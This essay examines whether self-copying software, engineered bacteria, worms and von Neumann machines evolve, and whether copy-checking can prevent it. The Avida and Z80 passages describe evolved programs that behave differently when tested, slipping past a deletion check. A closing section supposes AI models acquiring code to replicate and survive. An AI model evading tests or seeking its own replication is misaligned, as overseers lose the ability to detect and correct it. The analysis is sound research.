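Thomas Ray, an ecologist, looked for the same process in software. His paper *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer that he stocked with a single self-copying program. The program's descendants competed for memory and processor time. A program could write only to its own block of memory, but it could read and run its neighbours' instructions. When the memory filled, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest.

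Ray doubted that programs could evolve in ordinary machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out, because almost any random change would break a program. He therefore designed a more forgiving language with only 32 instructions. The language of Core War, a game in which programs attack one another in memory, has about $10^{11}$ if every combination of a command and its numbers counts separately. Tierra's programs also did not use numerical addresses. To jump elsewhere, a program searched for a short pattern that complemented one of its own, much as two proteins bind because their surfaces fit. According to Ray (1995), 48 of the ancestor's 80 instructions served only to form such patterns.

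Variation came from random bit flips in memory, copying errors, and instructions that occasionally gave slightly wrong results. The ancestor needed roughly 800 steps to copy itself, so a run of a billion steps covered more than a thousand generations.

A single flipped bit produced a parasite by turning the pattern that marked the ancestor's copying routine into the pattern that marked the end of the program. The mutant measured its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copied only those, so its offspring lacked the copying routine. They could still reproduce by running a neighbour's routine, and they did it faster because they had less to copy.

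When parasites became common, they ran short of hosts and their numbers fell. Programs immune to parasites then spread, as did programs that seized the processor time of any parasite that tried to use them. Later came programs that could reproduce only in groups, and others that exploited those groups. Self-sufficient programs also became shorter. The shortest had 22 instructions and copied itself in about a sixth of the processor time the ancestor needed. Ray had planned for the programs to evolve, but he had not planned any of these results.

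### Avida

Tierra rewarded only copying. Avida, a later system of the same kind, also gives extra processor time to programs that perform calculations, so they copy themselves sooner. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used it to see whether mutation and selection could produce a complicated function. They started 50 populations of 3,600 programs from an ancestor that could only copy itself. They rewarded nine logical operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest compares two numbers bit by bit and reports where they agree. The shortest program the researchers could write for it took 19 instructions.

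After about 15,000 generations, programs in 23 of the 50 populations could perform this operation. In another 50 populations, where only this operation was rewarded, no program could perform it. In the successful programs, it evolved from pieces of simpler operations that had already been rewarded. In the population that the researchers traced step by step, one mutation more than halved a program's fitness, but the next mutation could not have produced the new operation without it.

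Two years earlier, Claus Wilke and colleagues had used Avida to test "survival of the flattest", the idea that slower replicators can win because mutations harm them less. They bred two populations from each of 40 ancestral programs, with one population mutating at four times the rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the leading program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete, the faster one won at low mutation rates, but the slower one gained the advantage in every pair as the rate rose.

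A simple formula shows why. Let a program make $r$ copies per unit of time, let each copy carry $U$ new mutations on average, and let a share $h$ of mutations be fatal. If mutations strike independently, the chance that a copy escapes a fatal one is $e^{-hU}$, so the program produces working copies at the rate

$$r\,e^{-hU}$$

With half a mutation per copy, a fast program with $r = 1.5$ and $h = 0.8$ produces 1.01 working copies for every 0.86 from a slow program with $r = 1$ and $h = 0.3$. With two mutations per copy, the figures are 0.30 and 0.55. The slow program produces more working copies than the fast one above about 0.8 mutations per copy. At mutation rates beyond the error threshold, neither program can maintain itself.

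### Replication that stopped during a test

Ofria also tried, without success, to block every mutation that made a program replicate faster, because he wanted to study robustness to mutation separately from gains in speed. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, includes this case among its 32 anecdotes from researchers.

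Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to climb. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so the test rated them as harmless. He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. Programs then evolved to perform the rewarded calculations only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it still replicated faster on average than its parent. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main environment and deleting any program that replicated faster there than its ancestors.

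The system deleted the variants that replicated quickly under test conditions, which left those that replicated quickly only outside the test. The programs had no awareness of the test or intention to pass it. This is one researcher's account, not a controlled study, but a 2026 experiment measured something similar in programs that arose from random code.

### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a replicator that somebody wrote, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with 131,072 random programs. Each was 64 bytes long, in a language where only ten of the 256 possible byte values are commands. In each round, the system joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite itself, and then separated the halves. It set no task and gave no reward.

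Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, and self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of them. Few of these programs can have been there from the start. When the researchers planted a single hand-written replicator, it took over within 128 rounds in 22% of runs, but without one, only 3 runs in 1,000 had a takeover that early. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation, and the researchers concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

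Some of the same researchers have since weakened that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a detector that identifies a replicator when it first appears, before it has spread. When programs interacted, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs had been tested. Generating programs at random took 29 million, but only 450,000 if half of the bytes were commands. Gradual random change could also find a replicator in fewer programs than interaction, but only with byte frequencies that suited the task. With all byte values equally likely and one byte in a hundred changing at each step, it took 440 million programs. Interaction is still necessary for a replicator to spread, because a program needs other programs to copy itself into.

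Replicators seem to arise more readily in languages where they can be short. A given sequence of 4 bytes has about one chance in 4 billion of arising at random, while a given sequence of 25 bytes has about one in $10^{60}$. In a version of the language Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers managed to write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version. No replicator arose by itself in either version, although planted ones often took over. Similar experiments date back to the 1950s, when the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli produced self-copying patterns of numbers on a computer at Princeton. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) finds the parallel with the recent work quite close.

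Replicators that arise in this way continue to evolve. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) followed 524,288 programs of 32 bytes, written in the instructions of a real processor, the Z80. In each round, every program had a 1-in-64 chance of a random change to one byte. The programs were divided into 32 groups, each with its own formula to calculate. A program that gave correct answers was more likely to run with a partner, but it still had to copy itself into the partner's memory.

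Over a million rounds, programs appeared that could both copy themselves and calculate. The first replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved problems fell. Later ones used a built-in instruction that copies a whole block of memory. In one form of this replicator, only 4 bytes matter for copying, so at least seven in eight random changes leave it able to reproduce. Replicators of this type took over even when the researchers set no problems, though more slowly. One would expect this from Wilke's results, since the later type withstood mutation much better.

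Simple problems helped populations solve hard ones, as they had in Avida. Groups that occasionally exchanged programs solved far more problems than populations that worked on one problem in isolation, even though each isolated population was 32 times as large. But having to evolve a means of copying hindered the populations, which solved more of the hardest problems when Cicala and colleagues had the system copy programs automatically.

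Some of these programs evolved to behave differently when tested. The researchers gave a program fewer chances to run with a partner if it took many steps to reach its answer. Stopping early saved steps, but a program that stopped early when running with a partner would not copy itself. One storage location held the input number during the test and zero at other times. In some runs, programs evolved that stopped early only if that location was not zero. These programs remained a minority but became more common as the penalty for extra steps increased. As in Ofria's experiment, an incidental difference between the test and normal running was enough for selection to produce different behaviour in each.

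### Bacteria that lose their added genes

Most people who engineer bacteria want them to stay as they are. They often add a gene circuit, a set of genes that work together to do something such as make a drug or make the cell glow when it meets a certain chemical. *Genetic controllers for enhancing the evolutionary longevity of synthetic gene circuits* explains why these circuits tend not to last. The circuits use amino acids and ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, that the cell needs for its own growth. Sooner or later a copying error disables the circuit in some cell, and that cell's descendants outgrow the rest.

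The time this takes depends mainly on how much the circuit slows growth. Suppose one cell in a million has a broken circuit. If a working circuit halves the growth rate, the mutants divide twice each time the other cells divide once. The ratio of mutants to other cells then doubles with each generation of the other cells. Mutants make up half of the population after 20 of these generations, which bacteria in rich broth can complete in a day. They need about 180 generations if the circuit slows growth by 10%, and nearly 1,000 if it slows growth by 2%.

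Measurements support this reasoning. *Designing and engineering evolutionary robust genetic circuits* reports on a circuit that makes the gut bacterium *E. coli* glow in response to a signalling chemical. With the chemical present, no cells with a working circuit remained after 30 generations. Without it, the circuit was mostly idle, and the population kept about half of its circuit function for 300 generations. The loss with the chemical present repeatedly came from the same mutation, a deletion between two similar stretches of DNA, so the designers had unintentionally made the circuit easy to break.

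Other circuits have failed even sooner. In *Probing the operability regime of an engineered ribocomputing unit*, a red fluorescent protein disappeared from every line of bacteria within one day of growth, or 6.64 generations, while a green one lasted ten days. The researchers attributed the difference to the red protein's gene having many more copies per cell. *Probing the orthogonality and robustness of the mammalian RNA-binding protein Musashi-1* found that the glow from another circuit faded in about 20 generations.

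*Applications of synthetic biology in biomedicine* calls this instability the field's most stubborn technical bottleneck and describes two remedies. Byrom and Darlington designed a feedback controller that restrains the circuit and makes it last almost three times as long. Another method links the added gene to a gene the cell needs to survive, so a mutation that destroys the added gene is likely to damage the essential one too.

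Genetic containment, which is meant to stop engineered microbes from surviving outside the laboratory, can decay in the same way. A kill switch is a circuit that produces a poison if the cell escapes. Even when it is off, it usually leaks a little poison, so selection favours cells in which it has broken, and many kill switches have stopped working within days. Making cells depend on an artificial nutrient has been far more stable, because a cell cannot lose the dependence just by breaking a gene. In 2015 Daniel Mandell, George Church and colleagues redesigned essential proteins in *E. coli* so that they worked only with an amino acid not found in nature. In two weeks they found no mutants that could survive without it among about a trillion cells. But a 100,000-litre industrial fermenter can hold at least 100,000 times as many cells, so mutants too rare for the experiment to detect could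 still arise there.

### Computer viruses and worms

A computer virus copies itself into other programs or files, while a worm spreads across a network by itself. Both have multiplied in large numbers, but that has not been enough to make them evolve. In January 2003, a 376-byte worm called Slammer at first doubled its numbers every 8.5 seconds and infected about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. Nobody reported any change in its code as it spread.

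Improvements to computer worms have usually come from people. The first version of the Code Red worm, released in July 2001, chose its targets with a random-number generator that always started from the same value, so every copy attacked the same machines in the same order and the worm spread slowly. Within a week somebody had released a corrected version, which infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. The correction was small, but it did not arise from copying errors in the hundreds of thousands of attacks that the first version made.

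Some computer viruses vary from copy to copy because their programmers include a routine that encrypts or rearranges the code each time, so that antivirus software cannot recognise it. But every copy does the same thing, and each gets a new disguise instead of inheriting a successful one. Some malware also stays inactive when it detects that a security researcher is running it on a simulated machine. Ofria's programs did something similar, but programmers wrote this behaviour into the malware.

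One partial exception is the viruses that the antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev described in the 1990s, which were written in Microsoft Word's macro language. A fault in Word sometimes corrupted these viruses during copying, and some of the corrupted versions could still spread, so variants appeared that nobody had written. Most were damaged forms of the originals with no new abilities.

### Mutation rate and the share of mutants that work

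The contrast between these groups comes down to how many altered but working copies each produces. In the terms of the earlier formula, a copy carries $U$ mutations on average, and a share $1 - h$ of mutations leave it able to reproduce. When mutations are rare, the number of working variants among $N$ copies is therefore about

$$N\,U\,(1-h)$$

In the Z80 experiment, $N$ is 524,288 and $U$ is 1/64 per round. Once the robust replicators with 4 essential bytes have taken over, $1-h$ is at least 7/8, which gives more than 7,000 working variants per round. Slammer is 376 bytes (3,008 bits) long. If one bit in a trillion had changed undetected by any error check, its 75,000 infections would have produced about 0.0002 altered copies in total, including any that no longer worked.

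Bacteria copy their DNA accurately too. *E. coli* acquires roughly one mutation per thousand divisions, but a millilitre of dense culture contains about a billion cells, so each generation brings about a million new mutations. A mutation almost anywhere in an engineered circuit's essential parts may disable it, and the cell reproduces better without a working circuit. In a computer worm as short as Slammer, most of the code serves copying, so the worm has little code that it would benefit from losing.

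Ray mainly blamed the share of mutants that work. He called real machine code "brittle" because the ratio of working programs to possible programs is virtually zero. That seems to be the wrong ratio, since it must be virtually zero for DNA too. Evolution depends on how many of the programs one mutation away from a working program also work. In 2014 Eric Schulte, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues made random deletions, swaps and duplications in ordinary software, and on average more than a third of the changed programs still passed all their tests. The Z80 is also a real processor with ordinary machine code, though the experimenters made every memory address wrap around so that a stray instruction could not crash the system.

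Worms therefore seem to be stable more because copying errors are very rare than because their code is brittle. Ray did not rely on brittleness for safety. He kept Tierra's programs on a simulated computer partly because machine code, if it did evolve, might produce viruses that kept changing and were hard to eradicate. A worm that used an AI system to rewrite its code would not depend on copying errors for variation.

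### Systems built to evolve

The digital experiments cannot show how often a replicator designed for some other purpose would evolve, because their designers wanted evolution to happen. Ray invented a language for this, and the researchers who used Avida and the Z80 chose mutation rates high enough to give results within days or weeks. Systems in which nothing happens also attract less attention, although Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did publish the failure of SUBLEQ. They also mention an older system, Coreworld, in which a complex hand-written replicator died out because of its own copying errors.

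Gene circuits are better evidence on this point, since their designers tried to prevent change. But the bacteria that carry them inherited their genomes and copying machinery from ancestors that evolved over billions of years. The experiments therefore show that an engineered addition to an evolving organism can disappear quickly, but not that a machine designed from scratch would evolve. Computer viruses and worms, which people designed from scratch, have hardly evolved.

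The experiments do not settle how far such evolution could go. The programs had at most a few hundred instructions, and most had fewer than a hundred. Complex functions appeared where researchers rewarded both those functions and simpler steps towards them, whereas the RNA and the bacteria lost what they did not need. In long runs of Tierra, new kinds of program eventually became rare.

These programs also had an easier task than a physical machine would have. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that replicators of this kind mainly copy a description, while the host system does the construction. A factory that built other factories would have to turn its description into working parts, and an error in the description could stop production. Nobody has built a machine that makes a complete copy of itself from raw materials, so nobody has measured how often its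 copies would differ from the original or how many of the altered ones would work.

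## Can copying be made accurate enough to prevent evolution?

Worms such as Slammer hardly changed because computers and networks very rarely make a copying error that escapes detection. A designer could go further and have each machine compare every copy with the original and discard any that differ. If the comparison never failed, the machines would have no differences to pass on and so could not evolve. This is the strongest argument against using biology to predict what engineered replicators will become, because no organism can check its offspring this way.

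The argument works best if everything offspring inherit is in one place, where a machine can check it. The best-known design for a self-replicating machine comes close to that.

### Von Neumann's design

John von Neumann presented the design in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, to explain how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need both a complete plan of it and the equipment to carry out the plan. On that reasoning, each generation should be simpler than the last. A complete plan of a self-copying machine would also have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

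Von Neumann's solution was to use one description in two ways. His machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies, a copier, which duplicates descriptions, and a controller. It also carries a description of these parts, and it reproduces in three steps:

1. The constructor follows the description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The copier duplicates the description.
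3. The controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it.

The description does not have to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it without following its instructions. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* calls the two uses of the description translating and copying. Over the following decade, biologists discovered that cells use DNA in the same two ways.

If the copier makes a mistake, the offspring has a normal body but a faulty description, so it builds the fault into the bodies of its own offspring and gives them the faulty description too. Von Neumann expected most such errors to be lethal, since a machine with a badly built constructor or copier usually can't reproduce. But the description can also cover something that plays no part in reproduction, such as a product the machine makes. If the error is there, the machine can still reproduce, and all its descendants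 make the altered product.

### Designs that mutation breaks

Von Neumann wanted to understand how machines could become more complicated over the generations, so a design that survives some mutations suited him. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that a replicator meant for manufacturing doesn't need to survive mutations and should have a simpler design. It cites the engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularised the idea of molecular machines that copy themselves. Drexler thought that making such a machine able to evolve would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

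Freitas and Merkle take part of their reasoning from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Organisms tolerate small random changes because they arose through a long series of such changes, each of which left a working organism. An engineer moves between designs in large, deliberate steps, so a design one random change away from a working machine need not work. Freitas and Merkle would also avoid anything like sexual reproduction, which produces new combinations of working parts.

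This makes evolution less likely but does not rule it out. Ordinary software survives random changes fairly often, and nobody knows how a molecular factory would compare. Yudkowsky himself asked whether anyone had checked a replicator's design against the mutations it was likely to undergo.

A designer can also make errors fatal on purpose. Freitas and Merkle suggest using a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole description. If the number is wrong, construction stops or the machine destroys itself. They also helped write guidelines for the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded. These guidelines recommend encrypting the description so that any copying error turns it into gibberish. This requires a cipher that mixes the whole file together. With counter mode, a common way to encrypt long files, one wrong bit in the encrypted file produces just one wrong bit in the decrypted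 description, and the machine might still work.

### The error threshold

Only some copying errors would defeat a designer's purpose, so it helps to know how many errors a design can withstand without safeguards. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out this limit in 1971 for molecules that copy themselves.

Take a population in which one variant, the best, leaves $\sigma$ copies for every one that any other variant leaves. Its description has $L$ symbols, and each symbol has a probability $u$ of being wrong in a copy. If errors are independent, the probability that a copy is perfect is

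$$Q = (1-u)^L \approx e^{-uL}$$

Let $x$ be the best variant's share of the population. It produces $\sigma x$ copies, of which $\sigma Q x$ are perfect, while the others produce $1-x$. Errors that happen to restore the best variant are so rare that the calculation can ignore them. The share in the next generation is therefore

$$x' = \frac{\sigma Q x}{\sigma x + 1 - x}$$

The share stops changing when the denominator equals $\sigma Q$, which gives

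$$x = \frac{\sigma Q - 1}{\sigma - 1}$$

This is positive only if $\sigma Q > 1$, so the best variant must leave more than one perfect copy for each copy that a competitor leaves. Substituting $e^{-uL}$ for $Q$ and taking logarithms gives the maximum length:

$$L < \frac{\ln \sigma}{u}$$

With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and a tenfold advantage, the maximum length is $2.303 \times 10{,}000$, or about 23,000 symbols. At 1,000 symbols, the best variant makes up 89% of the population. At 10,000 it makes up 30%, and beyond 23,000 it disappears. A hundredfold advantage would only double the maximum length, but an error rate ten times lower would multiply it by ten.

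A replicator needs a long description to specify accurate copying machinery, but it needs accurate copying to preserve a long description. Early life may have faced this dilemma. Engineers can avoid it by supplying a good copier from the start.

A population within Eigen's limit can still evolve. Selection can preserve improvements only within that limit, and every species alive today is within it. To prevent evolution, a designer needs errors so rare that none is likely to occur in the whole history of the population.

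### Bacteria, children and files

DNA copying is very accurate but falls well short of that standard. According to Boudry and Friederich, the basic copying process gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, and proofreading and repair reduce the rate in complex cells to one in 10 billion or less. The rate per human generation is higher because an egg or sperm is the product of many cell divisions, up to several hundred for sperm.

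Suppose a one-terabyte file, which has $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, is copied with an error rate of one bit in $10^{15}$. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, call this rate desirable for self-replicating machines on the Moon and consider one in $10^9$ routine for spacecraft.

| What is copied | Length | Errors per symbol | Errors per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genome | 4.6 million letters | 2 in 10 billion | 0.001 |
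| Human child's genome | 6 billion letters | 1.2 in 100 million | about 70 |
| One-terabyte file, unchecked | 8 trillion bits | 1 in $10^{15}$ | 0.008 |

Each copy of the file has an average of 0.008 errors, about one nine-thousandth as many as the child's genome, although the file holds several hundred times as much information. That is still eight times as many errors per copy as in the bacterium, and bacteria evolve. If the copies were never checked, half of all lines of descent would have at least one error after 87 generations.

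### Checking each copy

The machine can easily check its copies with a hash function, which converts a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, here 256 bits. Changing even one bit of the file gives an unrelated string. The machine calculates the hash of each new copy, compares it with the hash of the original, and repeats the copying if they differ. At 0.008 errors per copy, it would have to repeat fewer than one copy in a hundred.

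A faulty copy passes only if it happens to have the same 256 bits as the original. For random errors this has a probability of $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$. Over $10^{40}$ copies, the expected number of undetected errors is

$$10^{40} \times 0.008 \times 2^{-256} \approx 7 \times 10^{-40}$$

which is roughly $10^{-39}$. Making $10^{40}$ copies at a trillion a second would take more than 20 billion times the present age of the universe.

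Humans could not prevent evolution by rejecting every altered copy. With an average of 70 new mutations per child, the chance of a child with none is $e^{-70}$, about 1 in $10^{30}$, so parents who did this would have no children. A bacterium could discard one copy in a thousand and still multiply, but it has no independent record to check the finished genome against. DNA repair compares one strand with the other, so it cannot detect a change once both strands carry it.

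The hash has to come from the first machine in the line. If each machine calculated a new hash from its own description, that hash would match the description even if it had been damaged since the parent's check. The description could then change gradually, even though each copy matched its parent perfectly.

Ellery and Eiben propose error-correcting codes, which add extra bits so that a machine can repair errors as well as detect them. Nesting these codes lowers the error rate as far as memory allows. Even so, they conclude that engineers would only slow evolution, because some error must eventually get through. For random errors in a hashed description, that would take too long to matter, but their conclusion is better founded for everything the calculation leaves out.

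### A damaged checker

The hash calculation assumes that the machine making the comparison works. Von Neumann discussed this problem after his 1948 lecture. A second machine can watch the first, but then nothing checks the second, and the two together make more errors than the first alone because they have more parts.

Von Neumann proposed reducing errors by having machines vote. Suppose that a machine makes one error in $10^{10}$ operations and a problem needs $10^{12}$ operations. The machine will make 100 errors on average, and its answer will be useless. Now let three such machines compare results after every operation and adopt the majority's. The vote can fail only if at least two machines err on the same operation, which has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-20}$. Over the whole problem, the risk is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, or one in 33 million. This assumes that the machines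 fail independently, so a flaw in their common design, or heat that affects all three, would defeat the vote.

If each machine checks its own description before it builds anything, one broken checker isn't enough to start evolution. An altered offspring with an intact checker will find the error and stop. Evolution can start only if the error also disables the offspring's checker.

Some invented figures give a sense of the odds. Suppose that a checker fails and passes everything once in $10^{12}$ copies, and that one error in a million disables checking in the offspring while leaving it fertile. The probability per copy is then

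$$10^{-12} \times 0.008 \times 10^{-6} = 8 \times 10^{-21}$$

This probability is still tiny, but it is about $10^{59}$ times the probability that a random error gets past the hash. Over $10^{40}$ copies, we would expect about $10^{20}$ lines of machines without a working check. A longer hash would not help, because the weak point is the equipment that does the checking. Selection would also slightly favour these lines, because they would not spend time on checking. Kill switches in bacteria decay for much the same reason.

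*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* therefore recommends spreading the controls over many parts of the machine, so that a machine built without them doesn't function. The checksum could also serve as a key without which construction cannot begin. A machine that lost the check would then be unable to reproduce.

### Faults in the body

A machine can have an error-free description and still pass on a defect. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who imagined a robot arm with a construction error that makes it likely to build the same error into other arms. He called this "physical mutation". Yudkowsky compared it to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way without any change in DNA. Offspring inherit such a fault from the parent's body, so a hash of the description cannot detect it. If arms with the fault built faster, selection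 would spread them. Such faults can probably take far fewer forms than a description can, which would limit how far selection could go.

Biologists have studied a more damaging possibility, in which errors in a cell's machinery lead to further errors. Kowald (2015), in *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?*, explains that cells build proteins with ribosomes, which are themselves partly made of protein. Inaccurate ribosomes build less accurate ribosomes, and in 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel suggested that this could continue until the cell stopped working, now called an error catastrophe. In models from the 1970s, ribosomes below a critical level of accuracy deteriorate until they fail, while above that level their error rate settles at a stable value. Living cells normally stay above the critical level.

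A simplified version shows where the two outcomes come from. Let $d$ be the share of a machine's proper function that is missing. Each new machine gets a share $a$ of its parent's defect, plus a new defect $e$ from its own construction:

$$d' = e + a\,d$$

If $a$ is less than 1, the defect settles at $e/(1-a)$. With $e = 0.05$ and $a = 0.5$, it rises from 5% to 7.5% and then 8.75%, and never exceeds 10%. If $a$ is 1 or more, the defect keeps growing until reproduction stops. A designer can therefore tolerate imperfect construction as long as worn tools don't make equally worn tools. One way to prevent this is to measure parts against the wavelength of a laser instead of against the parent's own parts.

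### Edits and learning

A hash confirms that a copy matches a reference, regardless of who made the reference, so someone who deliberately edits a description can calculate a new hash for the edited version. A digital signature would make this harder because it requires a secret key that the machines do not carry, but an editor who controls the machine can replace the part that checks the signature. Boudry and Friederich ask whether variation among AI systems will come mainly from copying errors or deliberate changes. The figures for digital copying suggest that copying errors will contribute almost nothing.

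Identical machines can also become different by learning. If they pass on what they have learned, their offspring inherit differences that no check would reject, because a machine's memory is supposed to change. An AI agent that copies its notes along with its program would do this. Freitas and Merkle therefore consider replicators less safe the more they can learn from their surroundings and the more memory they can pass on.

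Ellery and Eiben propose permanently setting the connections in their lunar machines' neural networks before the machines start work. They acknowledge that no two manufactured circuits are exactly alike, so each needs some adjustment to work well. Blocking all learning would also block that adjustment.

### Self-replicating space probes

Machines that copied themselves from star to star would be the hardest test of copying accuracy, since nobody could inspect or repair them. In the 1970s the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). In 1981 the physicist Frank Tipler extended the argument to von Neumann's machines. A civilisation would need to launch only one successful probe, because the probes would build more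 of themselves from local material at each star. Since we see no such probes in the solar system, Tipler concluded that no other intelligent civilisation has existed in the galaxy.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that probes multiplying like this would not stop at one per star and could consume much of the galaxy's matter. They concluded that a sensible civilisation would never build such probes and would destroy any it found. Their argument assumes that designers could not rely on a built-in limit to reproduction, so it depends partly on how accurately the probes copy that limit. It also requires every civilisation to be sensible, or some to be good at destroying probes.

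Copying the description should not be a problem. Making one probe for every star would take up to about $10^{12}$ copies, and even with the invented failure rate for checkers, the expected number of lines that escape checking is less than one in 100 million. Universe Today's *Maybe Self-Replicating Robot Probes are Destroying Each Other* reports the astrophysicist Duncan Forgan's suggestion that probes may prey on one another. If that depended on random errors turning some probes into predators, good checking would make it very unlikely.

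Kowald argues that the bodies would fail instead, "without a single bit being changed" in the probes' computers. In his model, each generation of probes keeps 95% of the function of the one before, so after $n$ generations a share $S = 0.95^n$ is left. Copying takes

$$T = \frac{425}{S - 0.1}$$

years, which is 500 years at first and becomes infinite when function falls to 10%. That happens at the 45th generation. With stars 5 light years apart and probes moving at a hundredth of the speed of light, the first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000. The probes never get beyond 225 light years, so civilisations could be common in the galaxy without any of their probes reaching us.

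Kowald's model assumes what it is meant to illustrate, because under its rule any loss, however small, eventually stops the probes. If $d$ is the fraction of function that is missing, the rule is $d' = 0.05 + 0.95\,d$, and $d$ approaches $0.05/0.05 = 1$, a total loss. If probes passed on 94% of a defect instead of 95%, $d$ would settle at 83%, leaving 17% of function, which is enough for copying to continue. Each step would then take nearly 7,000 years, but 20,000 steps across the galaxy would take only about 140 million years, roughly a hundredth of the galaxy's age.

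Kowald accepts, from the example of cells, that a stable probe is possible, but argues mainly that nobody would want to build one. Designers with limited lifespans and budgets want results soon, and greater accuracy requires more equipment and more rejected parts. He therefore expects them to choose an accuracy that allows fast copying but makes the probes fail after a few dozen generations. But he has no data on how copying time depends on accuracy. His explanation also has to hold for every civilisation, because a single one that cared about the distant future, or whose members did not age, would be enough to fill the galaxy. People already plan for the distant future in some cases, and have designed stores for nuclear waste to last 100,000 years.

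The model also gives every probe in a generation the same loss. Real probes would lose different amounts, and those in better condition would leave more offspring. If each probe built five others and more than one of them, on average, was as good as its parent, the line could continue indefinitely. Construction poor enough to threaten the probes would therefore also produce variation on which selection could act.

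*A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) raises a practical objection that may be more serious than Kowald's or Sagan and Newman's. It suggests that materials would age too much on journeys of 10,000 years or more, and that no probe could carry out every process needed to turn raw rock into finished parts. It questions whether anyone has worked out the full sequence even for iron. If these doubts are right, the probes would fail before the accuracy of their copying mattered. Even if they are wrong, each probe would find different ores at each star and would have to adapt its methods and perhaps its design. Any check strict enough to stop the probes from diverging would also reject the changes they needed.

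## What changes when new variants are designed rather than random?

Checking every copy prevents accidental changes but not deliberate ones. Engineers rewrite programs, and AI systems now help them, so engineered replicators could differ widely even if no copying errors occurred. Lewontin's conditions allow for this because they don't specify where variation comes from. In the Price equation, redesign belongs to the transmission term, the average difference between offspring and their parents. When the trait being measured is fitness, mutation usually makes this term slightly negative, but design can make it large and positive. A population can then change a lot with very little selection.

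### Predicting the effects of a change

Mutations arise whether or not they would help, whereas a designer can reject most bad ideas before building anything. If one change in 10,000 would improve a program, someone testing random changes needs 10,000 tests on average to find an improvement. If a designer can predict which changes will help well enough that one in ten of those tested is an improvement, the average falls to ten tests.

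Prediction also helps with changes that work only in combination, because a designer who understands how they interact can make them all at once. If two random changes each occur in one copy per million, they occur together in about one copy per trillion. Evolution can also make the changes one at a time, but only if a line with the first lasts long enough to acquire the second, which is unlikely when the first is harmful by itself. It did happen in Avida, where one line of programs acquired the second change after a first that more than halved a program's fitness.

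Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important likely difference between AI development and typical natural selection. They compare AI development to aircraft design, which relies on both trial and error and knowledge of aerodynamics. But they accept that AI developers understand their products much less well than aircraft designers do. In this respect, developers resemble plant breeders before modern genetics, who sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by reactivating a dormant gene. A change is directed only with respect to the effects its designer foresaw. If a new training method makes a model better at programming but also unexpectedly makes it less honest, the loss of honesty is as unplanned as a mutation.

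### Inheriting what was learned

With a few exceptions, animals don't pass on characteristics they acquire during life, although the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed in 1809 that they do. Every child, for example, has to learn to read from the beginning. Learning can still influence genetic evolution through the Baldwin effect, which Lo and Zhao mention. Individuals that learn a useful behaviour survive, and this gives selection time to favour genes that make the behaviour easier to learn.

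A program can pass on what it has learned directly, by copying its memory along with its code. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes between improvements that stay local, improvements that persist, and improvements that change how the system develops from then on. For example, an AI agent might correct a mistake within a single task, write the correction into notes that all later versions load, or rewrite the procedure that determines what goes into the notes. According to the survey, many current systems adapt persistently without necessarily changing their own update procedures. Errors can also persist, because every copy that loads the notes starts with any false lesson recorded in them.

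### Borrowing from unrelated systems

Bacteria can gain antibiotic resistance by acquiring genes from quite different bacteria, without needing the right mutation themselves. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a similar possibility for AI: a language model could predict which abilities it needs to replicate and survive, then find code that provides them and add it to its own. Companies already borrow from one another, and Boudry and Friederich expect this to be especially common where developers publish their models openly.

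If programs inherit only from their parents, everything in a successful program spreads together, including an objective that contributed nothing to its success. The gene for dwarfism among the Amish is spreading in this way. But if competitors borrow only the useful part of a program, its abilities can become universal while its objective stays rare.

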